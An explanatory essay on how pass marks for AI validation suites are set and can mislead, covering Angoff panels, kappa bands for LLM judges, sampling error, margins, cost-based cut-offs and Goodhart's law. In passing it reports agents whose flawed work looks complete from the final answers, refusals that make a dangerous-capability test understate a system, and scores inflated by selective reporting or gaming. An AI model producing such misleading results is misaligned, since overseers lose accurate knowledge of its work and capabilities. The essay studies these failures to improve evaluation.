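# Pass marks on validation suites: how cut-offs such as 80 and 60 percent shape human decisions

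## What a pass mark is and where 60 and 80 percent come from

A validation suite is a fixed set of test cases that an organisation runs on a system to decide whether the system is fit for use. The organisation usually combines the results into an aggregate score, most often the share of cases passed or a weighted average. A cut-off, also called a pass mark or threshold, is the score at which the prescribed action changes. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a teaching module for people who design examinations, cites histories that trace such standards back over 2,000 years. Schools and licensing bodies still depend on them, and developers of AI systems now use them too.

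Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, here by looking up orders and paying out money.) The company writes 50 test cases and a rule for deciding whether to deploy the agent. If the agent passes at least 80 percent of the cases (40 or more), the company deploys it. If it passes at least 60 percent but less than 80 (30 to 39 cases), a person examines it before anyone decides. If it passes less than 60 percent, the company does not deploy it.

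This is a three-zone rule, in which two cut-offs sort systems into accept, examine further and reject. The lower cut-off is also a gate if the company enforces it, so that nobody can release the agent until its score reaches 60 percent. If a manager can release the agent at 55 percent, the cut-off is only advice. The 50 cases stand in for the target property the company cares about, which is that the agent, when it deals with real customers, pays those who are owed money and nobody else.

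The way 50 results are added up can move an agent from one zone to another. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real suite of the same size at a large online marketplace, with 50 business questions for an agent that queries company data. Its scorers return yes, partial, no or unknown. A yes counts as 1, a partial as half and a no as zero, while unknowns are left out of the denominator and reported separately as a coverage rate. Under this rule, a refund agent with 34 clear passes, 4 partial passes, 6 failures and 6 undecided cases scores 36 out of 44, or 82 percent, and goes live. If the company counts undecided cases as failures, the same agent scores 36 out of 50, or 72 percent, and goes to a reviewer.

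The same study shows how poorly a score can reflect the property it is meant to measure. In 30 finance runs by the more capable of two model configurations, a grader who looked only at the final answers would have found all of them complete and plausible. The records of the agent's steps showed that it had relied on the wrong source table in 15 runs and skipped the required breakdown of the figures in 27. Kolli and colleagues feed their scores into what they call a decision framework and want experts to calibrate any threshold before it is used to block or permit a release.

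### Three decisions behind one number

A score can drive decisions about whether to deploy an agent, whether a person looks further, and how closely that person looks. The refund company's rule settles only the first two. An agent that scores 78 percent goes to a reviewer, but the rule doesn't specify whether she should read five transcripts or all 50, and the 78 at the top of the file may well influence her choice. An agent that scores 81 percent doesn't require review, although someone might still look.

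The decisions deserve separate treatment because mistakes in them have different consequences. A wrong deployment harms customers, whereas an unnecessary review takes some hours of staff time. A careless review is harder to notice, because the middle zone still formally exists but no longer gives the protection it was meant to give. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it adequately, mainly affects the review.

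### How organisations set a cut-off

Cizek borrows the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a passing score, which is a point on the score scale that represents that level. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, treats the performance standard as a matter of policy and the passing score as the way to put that policy into operation. A company that writes "80 percent" without describing an agent that is only just good enough has set a passing score without a performance standard.

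The easiest way to choose a cut-off is to follow convention and adopt a figure that others use, as software teams may do with Google's levels for code coverage (the share of a program's code that its tests run). But the same percentage can mean different things on different tests. *Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for examiners in medical education, notes that competent students can fail when the items are unusually hard, and that students who lack the competence can pass when the items are easy. Similarly, an 80 percent cut-off sets a different standard on 50 routine refunds than on 50 attempted frauds.

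Another way to set a pass mark is to compare with a group. Examiners once used the candidates themselves, for example by setting the pass mark one standard deviation below the group's mean. For an AI system, the natural group is the people who now do the work. If the company's own staff pass 44 of the 50 cases, it might require the agent to pass 44 as well. Passing then means that the agent has at least matched the staff's score, which is a good standard only if the staff perform well enough.

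The most elaborate way to set a pass mark is to have experts judge each item. The psychometrician William Angoff proposed the best-known version in 1971. He suggested going through a test with a "minimally acceptable person" in mind, deciding whether that person could answer each item, and counting the items they could answer to get the pass mark. In a footnote, he described the variation most examiners now use, in which judges state the probability that such a person would answer each item correctly.

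In practice a panel first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate. Each judge then works alone and estimates, for every item, what share of borderline candidates would get it right. The University of Edinburgh (2024) tells its judges to meet and discuss an item if their estimates span more than 0.2, to look at real performance data where they have any, and then to estimate again independently. The averages, summed over all items, give the pass mark. For five of the refund company's cases, the final estimates might look like this (all figures invented):

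| Case | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund within the time limit | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Request after the time limit | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wrong order number | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two orders in one message | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Refund to a stranger's card | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 3.85 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

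Judge B had first put the last case at 0.40 but changed the estimate after the discussion. The pass mark is 3.75 out of 5, or 75 percent. If the other 45 cases averaged the same, the pass mark for the whole suite would be 37.5 out of 50, so the agent would need 38 passes, two fewer than the 40 the company picked. The method is designed to lower the mark further when the cases are harder.

Real panels disagree more than this. Cizek reproduces 13 judges' estimates for a 10-item test. The judges' individual pass marks ran from 57 to 82 percent in the first round and from 63 to 79 percent in the second. Their final average was 73.8 percent, which in practice meant 8 correct answers out of 10. Ricker sees a problem with the narrower range in the second round, because agreement produced by discussion and performance data may no longer reflect what each judge believes about the candidates. A 1993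 report for the National Academy of Education called the procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate.

There is an older dispute about whether a correct cut-off exists at all. Gene Glass wrote in 1978 that attempts to set standards were either "blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises. Cizek would stop searching for a true cut-off and judge the process instead, much as a court considers due process, by asking whether the people who set the number followed a rational system of rules and can explain it. On that view, an Angoff panel has an advantage over a borrowed 80 percent even if its number is no truer, because a critic can see which estimates produced it and argue with them.

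The method can also produce a three-zone rule, since Ricker notes that judges can set several cut-offs on one test by imagining a different borderline group for each. She also thinks it prudent to leave a "region of indecision" between performance levels, one standard error of measurement wide (roughly, the typical gap between a candidate's observed score and the score that a perfectly dependable test would give). Candidates who land there would be retested until they fall clearly on one side, though she doubts that this is often feasible. The refund company's middle zone looks similar, but its width comes from two round numbers, and a person's opinion, rather than another test, settles the results that fall inside it. A company could instead set its cut-offs by weighing the harm of a wrong release against the loss from a wrong refusal.

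### The agreement bands

Lines at 60 and 80 often have none of this work behind them. A well-documented case comes from the statistics of agreement between raters, where researchers want to know how far two people who sort the same items into categories agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. It is not a percentage of items. If two graders each pass half of all cases, chance alone gives 50 percent agreement, and an observed 90 percent yields a kappa of 0.80. If each passes nine cases in ten, chance gives 82 percent, and the same observed 90 percent yields only 0.44.

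Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, attached words to ranges of kappa: "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts gives the lines at 0.6 and 0.8. Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans. The formula above gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair", though the Winnipeg figure is within 0.01 of "slight".

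Later authors kept the same cut-offs but changed the labels. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the original scale beside a 1991 version by the statistician Douglas Altman, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor". The text also warns that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), proposed stricter limits for his own coefficient, alpha. His *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 again means perfect agreement. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, in a manual for coding software, reports that he recommends rejecting data below 0.667 and considering them reliable in most cases from 0.800, with stricter criteria where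 a result could endanger someone's life. In 1980 he had allowed "tentative conclusions" between those two values, which makes this a three-zone rule with cut-offs close to the refund company's. He too was uneasy about the numbers, and in 2004 he called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

The resemblance does not prove that anyone who writes 60 and 80 into a release rule took them from these authors, since people often choose round numbers anyway. But researchers do use the bands in AI testing to help them approve automated graders. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's output, and its developers usually check it against human graders first. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six human annotators and cites Landis and Koch for the word "substantial". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance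 Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies the same word to a panel of models that grades replies to users with signs of psychosis. The panel's overall kappa against the human consensus was 0.74, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.97 down to 0.34 for whether a reply embellishes, which is only "fair" in the same scheme.

A judge with a good overall figure may also do worse on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. One judge in the review, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form but 0.24 on altered ones.

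Some researchers replace or supplement the bands with a comparison to human graders. *EUDAIMONIA* compares its 0.71 with a kappa of 0.76 between pairs of humans. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) prints the Landis and Koch bands but classes a judge as human-like only if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. The judges that qualified scored between 0.781 and 0.816, so the old cut-off of 0.8 would have excluded some of them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) defends its judges on the grounds that their agreement with humans falls within the range of agreement among the humans. This is a better reason than a Landis and Koch label, but it depends on how closely the humans agree. On one of that paper's three scores, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so a judge at 0.63 would also have fallen within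 the range.

If the refund company uses such a judge, its pass decision depends on two cut-offs. Someone approved the judge because its kappa met the first, and the judge's grades then determine whether the agent meets the second, 80 percent.

### Tests on which a high score is a warning

A high score on the refund suite counts in favour of release, but a high score on a test of dangerous capability counts against it. If the 50 cases were instead attempts to break into practice computer networks, 40 successes would be a reason for restraint, perhaps stronger safeguards or no release at all, and five would give some reassurance. The thresholds that Anthropic and other AI developers set for dangerous capabilities work this way. A reader who sees only a score and a threshold therefore cannot tell whether a score above the threshold is good news or bad.

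The direction also determines which testing faults are dangerous. Crashes, refusals and badly written instructions all lower a score. On a quality test they hold back an agent that may be fine, but on a dangerous-capability test they make an agent look safer than it is. The weaker configuration in Kolli and colleagues' study gave up early in 73 percent of its runs. Their method includes a check for this before anyone interprets the scores, and the team discards or reruns an invalid batch. On a break-in test, a team that scored an invalid batch anyway could mistake refusal for inability.

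The cautious way to count undecided cases reverses too. The refund agent had 36 points and 6 undecided cases. Counting those cases as failures was cautious because it lowered the score from 82 to 72 percent and sent the agent to a reviewer. On a break-in suite with a danger line at 80 percent, the same choice would be incautious, because it would move the agent from above the line to below it.

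## What a score near the line can and cannot show

Suppose the refund company has settled how to count undecided cases, and its agent passes 40 of the 50, exactly the minimum the rule requires. The company wants to know the agent's true pass rate, the share of all customers' requests that it would handle correctly. The 50 cases are only a sample of those requests. Another 50 would have produced a somewhat different score, and a small difference near the cut-off can change the decision.

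### Sampling error with 50 cases

The binomial distribution gives the size of this effect, on the assumption that the cases are independent draws from the requests customers really send and that each ends in a pass or a failure. An agent with a true pass rate of p passes exactly k of the 50 cases with probability

C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 50. Adding the terms from k = 40 to k = 50 gives the agent's chance of going live. At a true rate of 75 percent the sum is 0.26, so an agent that belongs in the middle zone escapes review about one time in four. At 85 percent the sum is 0.88. An agent that deserves to pass therefore misses the cut-off in about 12 percent of runs, and a reviewer spends hours on it for little benefit.

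| True pass rate | Chance of at least 40 out of 50 | Chance of at least 400 out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 75% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 78% | 44% | 15% |
| 80% | 58% | 53% |
| 85% | 88% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a suite ten times as large. The typical error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n cases, which for the 75 percent agent is 6.1 percentage points with 50 cases and 1.9 points with 500. With 500 cases, that agent passes in only about one run in 200. An agent at 78 percent still passes 15 percent of the time, because a larger suite helps less as the true rate approaches the pass mark. The company would need about 4,500 cases to limit an agent with a true rate of 79 percent to a 5 percent chance of passing.

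At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 40 passes out of 50 are compatible with any true pass rate from about 66 to 90 percent. The company can therefore be fairly sure that its agent's true rate is above 60 percent, but it has almost no idea whether that rate is above or below 80 percent.

Even this is optimistic if the cases resemble one another. Fifty cases that are really ten requests in five wordings each carry less information than 50 separate requests, because an agent that misunderstands one wording will probably misunderstand the other four. And if the company invented its cases instead of sampling them from real traffic, the calculation no longer describes real customers at all. (Whether the cases measure the right property is a further matter.)

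### Repeated attempts and selected cases

An engineer whose agent scores 37 will usually change something and run the suite again. Suppose that the changes do nothing, that the agent's true rate stays at 75 percent, and that the engineer makes five independent attempts and reports the best. The chance that at least one of them reaches 40 is

1 − (1 − 0.262)⁵ = 0.78.

Reporting only the best of five runs raises this agent's chance of passing from about one in four to about three in four. For a worse agent, with a true rate of 70 percent, the chance rises from 8 to 34 percent. Nobody has cheated in any obvious sense, and the reported run did score 80 percent, but readers of the report need to know about the other four runs.

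Five runs on the same 50 cases are seldom fully independent. If the agent did the same thing every time, repetition would gain nothing. How much an agent varies depends on its task. When Kolli and colleagues ran each of their 50 business questions three times, the more capable configuration changed its choice of tables or its interpretation of the query on 41 of them. These were changes in method, so the count does not show how much the pass rate moved. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found much less variation on a simpler task, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Over five unchanged runs, an average of 2.78 percent of the labels differed between any two runs, and 5.42 percent of the questions changed label at least once. An engineer with an agent this steady would gain far less from rerunning a fixed suite than the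 78 percent suggests.

The grader can vary too. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products, and uses a language model to grade the finished work. When the grader scored one fixed set of outputs five times, the overall score ranged only from 85.52 to 86.26 percent. A detailed scoring guide and the results of separate factual checks helped keep its scores consistent. With these, its scores on single outputs had a standard deviation of 1.41 points, compared with 4.51 points when it received one general prompt. With the general prompt, an output close to a cut-off could easily pass on one grading and fail on the next.

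Selecting the cases after the fact has much the same effect as selecting the run. Yorke compared eight reasonable setups of the same classifier, which differed in details such as whether the prompt contained worked examples. When she kept only the 908 of 1,199 questions on which all eight agreed, the accuracy of her default setup rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, though no labels changed. The exclusion removed half of the questions on public lands and moved a system from the middle of the refund company's review zone to within a point of release, although an analyst might defend it on the grounds that disputed questions are ambiguous. It also left some doubtful labels in place, since on 191 questions the eight setups agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders.

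### Asking for a margin

One way to address both sampling error and selection is to fix everything in advance, test once on fresh cases, and require a result comfortably above the target. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure of this kind on 16 AI systems that audit patient records. Each system answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each verdict. Verdicts at or above a chosen confidence level stood, and the rest were to go to a clinician. The researchers used half of the cases to set that level for each system, then kept it fixed and used the other 375 to decide whether the system and its reviewers together met a target of 76 percent correct.

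To qualify, a system needed a one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound of at least 76 percent, so a score of 76 was not enough. The bound is calculated so that it exceeds the true rate in no more than about 5 percent of tests. The model GLM-5.2 provides the clearest argument for this rule. Its estimated reliability was 76.2 percent, just above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5, so it failed. Working alone, GLM-5.2 had been as accurate as any system on the development cases. It sent only 10.9 percent of its verdicts to a clinician, so nearly all of its result depended on a measured success rate, which is subject to sampling error.

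Chatrath and colleagues also found how much selection inflates a result. Across a range of targets, when they picked each confidence level to just meet the target on the development cases, only 46 percent of the resulting policies qualified on fresh cases. When they aimed five points higher in development, 95 percent did. A setting chosen because it did well on one set of cases tends to do worse on the next, for the same reason that the best of five runs overstates an agent's performance.

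Such a margin protects against lucky passes, but it also causes some good systems to fail. To get a lower bound of 80 percent from its 50 cases, the refund company would have to require 45 passes, or 90 percent. An agent with a true rate of exactly 80 percent would then pass less than 5 percent of the time. But an agent with a true rate of 85 percent would pass only 22 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 90 percent only 62 percent. With 500 cases, the requirement drops to about 83 percent, and the 85 percent agent passes roughly nine times in ten. With the margin in place, only adding more cases reduces the number of unlucky failures.

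*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a simulation of a company comparing a new version with an old one. AGO is a release gate that an IT consultancy uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. In the simulation, the old version passed between 80 and 90 percent of cases, depending on the type of case, and the new version's pass rate was five points lower for every type. A naive gate released the new version whenever its score was no more than three points below the old one's. The AGO gate calculated the probability that the new version was more than three points worse, sent the new version to a person if that probability reached 0.4, and blocked it at 0.8.

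With 50 cases, the naive gate released 38.1 percent of the worsened versions and the AGO gate 34.5 percent. With 200 cases, the figures were 29.3 and 22.2 percent. The AGO gate released fewer worsened versions at every size, though the difference at 50 cases was less than four points. It also held back more versions that were exactly as good as the old one, blocking 39.3 percent of them or sending them to review, against 32.1 percent for the naive gate. A laxer setting, with review starting at a probability of 0.5, sometimes released more worsened versions than the naive gate did. The probabilistic gate shows the uncertainty and lets a company send doubtful versions to review, but it has no more data than the naive gate.

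### What an average hides

Even a score without any sampling error can mislead, because the same average can come from very different patterns of failure. Take a suite of 100 cases, of which 80 are routine and 20 critical. In the refund company's suite, the critical cases might be attempts by strangers to collect other people's money. An agent that passes 95 percent of the routine cases and 20 percent of the critical ones scores

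0.95 × 80 + 0.20 × 20 = 76 + 4 = 80,

and goes live. It has let 16 of the 20 thieves succeed. Another agent could reach 80 by stopping all 20 thieves and bungling a quarter of the routine requests. The rule treats the two alike.

Weighting the cases to match real traffic would make this worse. Zeloni and colleagues note that testers often deliberately include more critical cases than customers produce, so an unweighted average reflects the design of the suite. They let a client supply weights that reflect traffic or business importance. If only two real requests in 100 were attempts at theft, the agent that stops a fifth of them would have a traffic-weighted score of 93.5 percent.

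*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) would require a minimum score on every dimension of quality as well as on the average. Its example is a nonprofit system that drafts statistical reports for defence lawyers who want to show racial disparity in Californian sentencing. A language model judged 30 reports on nine dimensions, 15 times each, and the average was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the reports scored only 0.74 for comparing the statistical methods and reconciling them where they disagreed, and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. The system would have failed a uniform minimum of 0.80 on both dimensions, which a lawyer would very much want to get right in court. The team decided to do another round of work.

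The minimum of 0.80 was an illustration added after the scores were known. Komarla and Szymanski had set no minimums beforehand, and they regard this as a lesson, since a team that sees the scores first can choose a threshold to fit them. Whether reports meet a minimum also depends on the grader. Three human experts gave the statement of limits an average of 0.96 and the judge gave it 0.75, so the same reports pass on that dimension with the experts and fail with the judge. The team could not simply prefer the experts' scores, because the experts' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.08, barely above chance.

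Separate minimums also make the sampling problem worse, because each rests on fewer cases. Suppose that 10 of the refund company's 50 cases are critical and that it requires at least 8 passes among them. An agent with a true pass rate of 60 percent on such cases would meet that minimum 17 percent of the time. Adding minimums also gives a good system more chances to fail by accident. If it has a 5 percent chance of missing each of nine independent minimums, it has a 37 percent chance of missing at least one.

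A minimum score for each component adds less when the required average is high. In *EverydayBench*, an output passes if its overall score is at least 85 percent and no component scores below 3 out of 5. Huang and colleagues found that dropping the component rule would have let through only 5 more of 1,463 runs, since work that averages 85 percent rarely contains a very poor part. An output with a very poor part could much more easily meet a 60 percent cut-off.

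The AGO gate goes further and blocks a whole version for one critical failure in one case, whatever the average and even if someone has mistakenly configured that check as information only. Its fixed list of critical failures includes leaked personal data, forbidden phrases and answers drawn from the wrong source. Such a rule would stop an agent that let even one thief succeed, as well as the one that let 16 succeed. Missing evidence cannot produce a pass either. A case with no results counts as "not evaluable", and the version then goes to a person at best.

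Blocking a release for any failure on a critical list does little to prevent rare failures. If an agent leaks personal data in 1 percent of its dealings, a suite of 50 cases has only a 39 percent chance of containing a leak. A system that passes all ten critical cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 26 percent on cases of that kind, at the 95 percent confidence level. A faulty check that raises a false alarm in 1 percent of cases would also block 39 percent of flawless 50-case runs. Zeloni and colleagues tested their probabilistic comparison of versions by simulation but did not test the list of critical failures, so they did not measure how often the list prevents harm or blocks a sound release.

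### Deriving the line from costs

Nothing so far explains why the line should be at 80 percent. One way to answer is to work out what the company gains and loses. Let B be the gain from a refund handled correctly and L the loss from one handled wrongly, both compared with leaving the work to the present staff. An agent with a true pass rate of p then brings in, per request,

pB − (1 − p)L.

If a success gains B and a failure loses L, an agent with success rate p breaks even when p = L/(B + L) and is worth deploying above that rate. If a failure loses four times what a success gains (L = 4B), the break-even rate is 80 percent. If it loses one and a half times as much (L = 1.5B), the rate is 60 percent, and if it loses 99 times as much, the rate is 99 percent. A company that adopts an 80 percent cut-off for unsupervised release is therefore acting as if L were 4B, whether or not anyone has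 thought about it.

A middle zone appears once the company can pay for checking. Suppose a staff member reviews each refund before the money goes out, at a cost of 0.2B, and stops half of the wrong ones. Suppose also that a stopped mistake costs nothing further and that the reviewer never holds up a correct refund. With L = 4B, the value per request in units of B is 5p − 4 without review, 3p − 2.2 with review, and zero if the company holds the agent back.

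| True pass rate | Deployed without review | Deployed with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.50 | −0.10 | hold back |
| 75% | −0.25 | +0.05 | review |
| 80% | 0.00 | +0.20 | review |
| 85% | +0.25 | +0.35 | review |
| 90% | +0.50 | +0.50 | either |
| 95% | +0.75 | +0.65 | no review |

Review is better than holding back when the score is above about 73 percent, and worse than deploying without review when it is above 90. At 80 percent, the line for release in the two-way calculation, the company does better to keep reviewing. The calculation that includes review gives the company's own cut-offs of 60 and 80 percent if L is 2B and the cost and quality of review stay the same. Those cut-offs are therefore defensible for a company whose failures cost twice what its successes bring in, but too low for one whose failures cost four times as much.

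A single L also assumes that all failures are equally bad, as an average score does. Suppose a bungled routine refund costs B and a successful theft costs 20B. Over 100 cases, an agent that fails 4 routine and 16 critical cases loses 244B, while an agent that fails 20 routine cases and no critical ones gains 60B. Both score 80 percent. A company that can estimate even roughly what each kind of failure costs would do better to calculate the expected loss directly than to look for the right cut-off on a score that mixes them.

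The cost-based lines apply to the true pass rate, but the company has only a score. If it cares only about its average gain, it should act on its best estimate of the true rate. Also requiring a lower confidence bound, as Chatrath and colleagues do, adds caution that is not in the cost figures. That is reasonable if L leaves something out, such as harm the company could not undo, but it will sometimes lead the company to hold back an agent whose gains would have exceeded its costs.

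The weakest figure in the calculation is the share of mistakes that the checker stops, assumed to be 50 percent. If it were 80 percent, review would be the best choice from about 56 to 94 percent. If it were 25 percent, the two lines would meet at 80 percent and the middle zone would disappear, because review would never beat both alternatives. Only experiments can show how carefully people check a system they know has scored well.

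In their hospital study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correctly settle 90 percent of the verdicts the systems sent on, since no clinician actually reviewed them. For each system, they also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which it would still qualify. This was 66 percent for GPT-5.5, well below the assumed rate, but 89 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna, so reviewers only slightly worse than assumed would have disqualified it. The assumption also meant that no combination of system and reviewer could do better than 90 percent. A constant rate is probably generous, because clinicians receive the cases on which the system was least confident, and these may well be the hardest. The lower bound accounts for sampling error in the system's own verdicts, but not for error in the assumed reviewer success rate.

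Their design improves on checking every case because it sends people only the doubtful ones. How many it sends depends on how well a system's confidence separates its mistakes from its successes. On the development cases, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to meet the 76 percent target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of the fresh cases to a clinician, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. A single pass mark for accuracy would have missed this difference. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different levels of confidence in the whole study, and the only policy under which it qualified sent every case to a person.

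### Cut-offs inside the score

The refund company's rule takes the result of each case as given, but that result often depends on another cut-off for what counts as a pass. This earlier cut-off can strongly affect the final score. *EverydayBench* shows this clearly, because Huang and colleagues recalculated their results with five different pass marks for individual tasks. The percentages below are the share of tasks passed, for all 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and software and for three of the strongest combinations.

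| Score needed to pass a task | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 53.9 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.2 | 68.8 | 49.4 | 29.9 | 13.0 |

If a company applied the refund rule to these results, Opus 5.5 would go live with a task pass mark of 75 percent, go to a reviewer at 80, and stay out of use at 85, although its work would be the same in each case. The order of the systems hardly changed. Between pass marks of 75 and 90 percent, the rank correlation with the order at 85 never fell below 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). So the benchmark is a fairly robust guide to which system is better, whichever pass mark its designers choose. But a release rule depends on whether the better system is good enough, which the benchmark cannot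 show.

Scores can also go out of date. *EverydayBench* checks the agents' claims against live web pages, where prices and opening hours change. When Huang and colleagues graded the same finished work again later, its average score had fallen from 68.98 percent to 63.01 after 20 days and 61.42 after 30. Work that clears a pass mark by a few points one month may miss it the next, even though the agent has not changed.

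The cut-off for passing each answer may also work for one kind of material and fail for another. In AGO, a model judges whether each answer is faithful to the documents behind it, and an answer passes if it scores at least 0.8. Zeloni and colleagues tested this setting on 1,200 labelled answers from 12 public collections. They compared the judge's passes and failures with the labels using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. With GPT-4o as the judge, the coefficient ranged from 0.62 on web search questions to 0.04 on questions about consumer electronics manuals. If a company checked its 0.8 setting on web searches and then used it on manuals, the gate would still run but would barely separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones. Zeloni and colleagues therefore want at least 100 human-labelled cases from each new field before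 a judge's score may block a release. That would expose a judge that doesn't work in the field, though labelling 100 cases requires twice as many judgments as the refund company's whole suite.

The same problem affects the line that decides whether a person looks at an output. British guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers, and Yorke tried a simple version of this on her classifier. Her program flagged an output for review if, at a chosen point in it, the model gave no valid topic a probability of at least 0.99. The eight setups were between 68.2 and 70.3 percent accurate, with no statistically significant differences among them, yet the same threshold flagged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent of their outputs. An office with 1,200 outputs would have had about 11 to review under one setup and about 490 under another.

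In the default setup, the threshold flagged 36.0 percent of the outputs, and the rest were 83.6 percent accurate, compared with 69.6 percent for the whole set. When the model was asked to reason step by step before answering, the threshold flagged 0.9 percent, and the rest were 68.7 percent accurate, practically the same as the whole set. Yorke warns against concluding that reasoning makes models overconfident. When reasoning comes first, her program may have read the probability before the model reached its final label, so the number may not have measured confidence in the answer. The threshold was 0.99 throughout, so an office using the same program could not have detected this problem from the threshold alone.

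The official documents that Yorke collected include a British framework for testing AI in government, which gives the example of a threshold met when reviewers judge more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. Neither the British documents nor the European Union's AI Act prescribes a common measure or threshold, and both leave much of the choice to the bodies that build or use a system. That is sensible if L differs between services. It also means that whoever sets up the test makes most of the decisions that determine which side of the line a system falls on, including how many cases to run, which to leave out and what counts as a pass.

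## Goodhart's law and the theory of gaming a cut-off

The calculations so far mostly assume that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the rule. But the engineers who build a refund agent, and any vendor who sells one, know that 40 passes out of 50 are enough for release. They can respond by building a better agent or by finding some other way to raise the score. People usually discuss the second response as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it.

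### Three versions of the law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, reports that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that a statistical pattern of this kind "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control.

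Goodhart meant his law as a joke and based it on limited observation. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he still called it a throwaway line. Some of the collapse he described may have been bad luck, since a measure chosen for having the best record will often do worse afterwards, just as the best of five test runs will often be followed by a worse one. The blog account adds that authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation. A manager who chose the 80 percent line may likewise not check closely how an agent reached it.

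In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) argued that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators where teachers aimed at general competence.

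The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more universities expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

Goodhart's remark implies that the link between suite scores and service to customers will tend to weaken after the company adopts its rule, however strong it was before. In Campbell's version, the damage depends on the stakes attached to the score, and the engineers' work may itself get worse. Strathern's version is the easiest to refute because it has no "tend to", so a single target that remained a good measure would be a counterexample.

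### Four ways a score and a goal separate

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce such failures. In its basic model, a regulator cannot act on the true goal, G, so it accepts every option whose score on a measure, M, reaches a threshold. The refund company does the same, with M as the share of the 50 cases passed and G as the agent's performance with real customers.

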